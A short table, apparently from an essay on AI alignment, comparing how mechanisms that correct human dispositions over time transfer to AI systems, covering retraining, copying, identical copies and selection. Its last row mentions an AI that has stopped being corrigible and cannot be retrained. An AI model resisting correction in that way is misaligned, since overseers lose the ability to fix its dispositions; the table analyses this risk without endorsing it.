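| A fixed disposition falls further behind as the world changes | Transfers | The gap keeps growing until somebody retrains the AI |
| Copying introduces errors | Fails to transfer | Error correction can preserve weights for centuries, whether or not they still suit the world |
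| Nobody can consult earlier minds | Fails to transfer | Operators can restart a stored AI, but it keeps the dispositions of its own era |
| Inborn dispositions take many generations to correct | Depends on how the AI is run | Regular retraining can keep the gap to a few years, but only for changes that trainers notice |
| Individuals differ, so they seldom all fail together | Depends on how the AI is run | Identical copies share their faults, while systems with different training share fewer |
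| Selection changes which dispositions are common | Depends on how the AI is run | It needs competing systems that differ, which a single operator could avoid |
| Knowing a disposition's purpose does not bring caring about it | Transfers | Only an AI that already cares about the purpose has a reason to adjust |
| Correction needs no cooperation from the individual | Fails to transfer | Engineers may be unable to retrain an AI that has stopped being corrigible |
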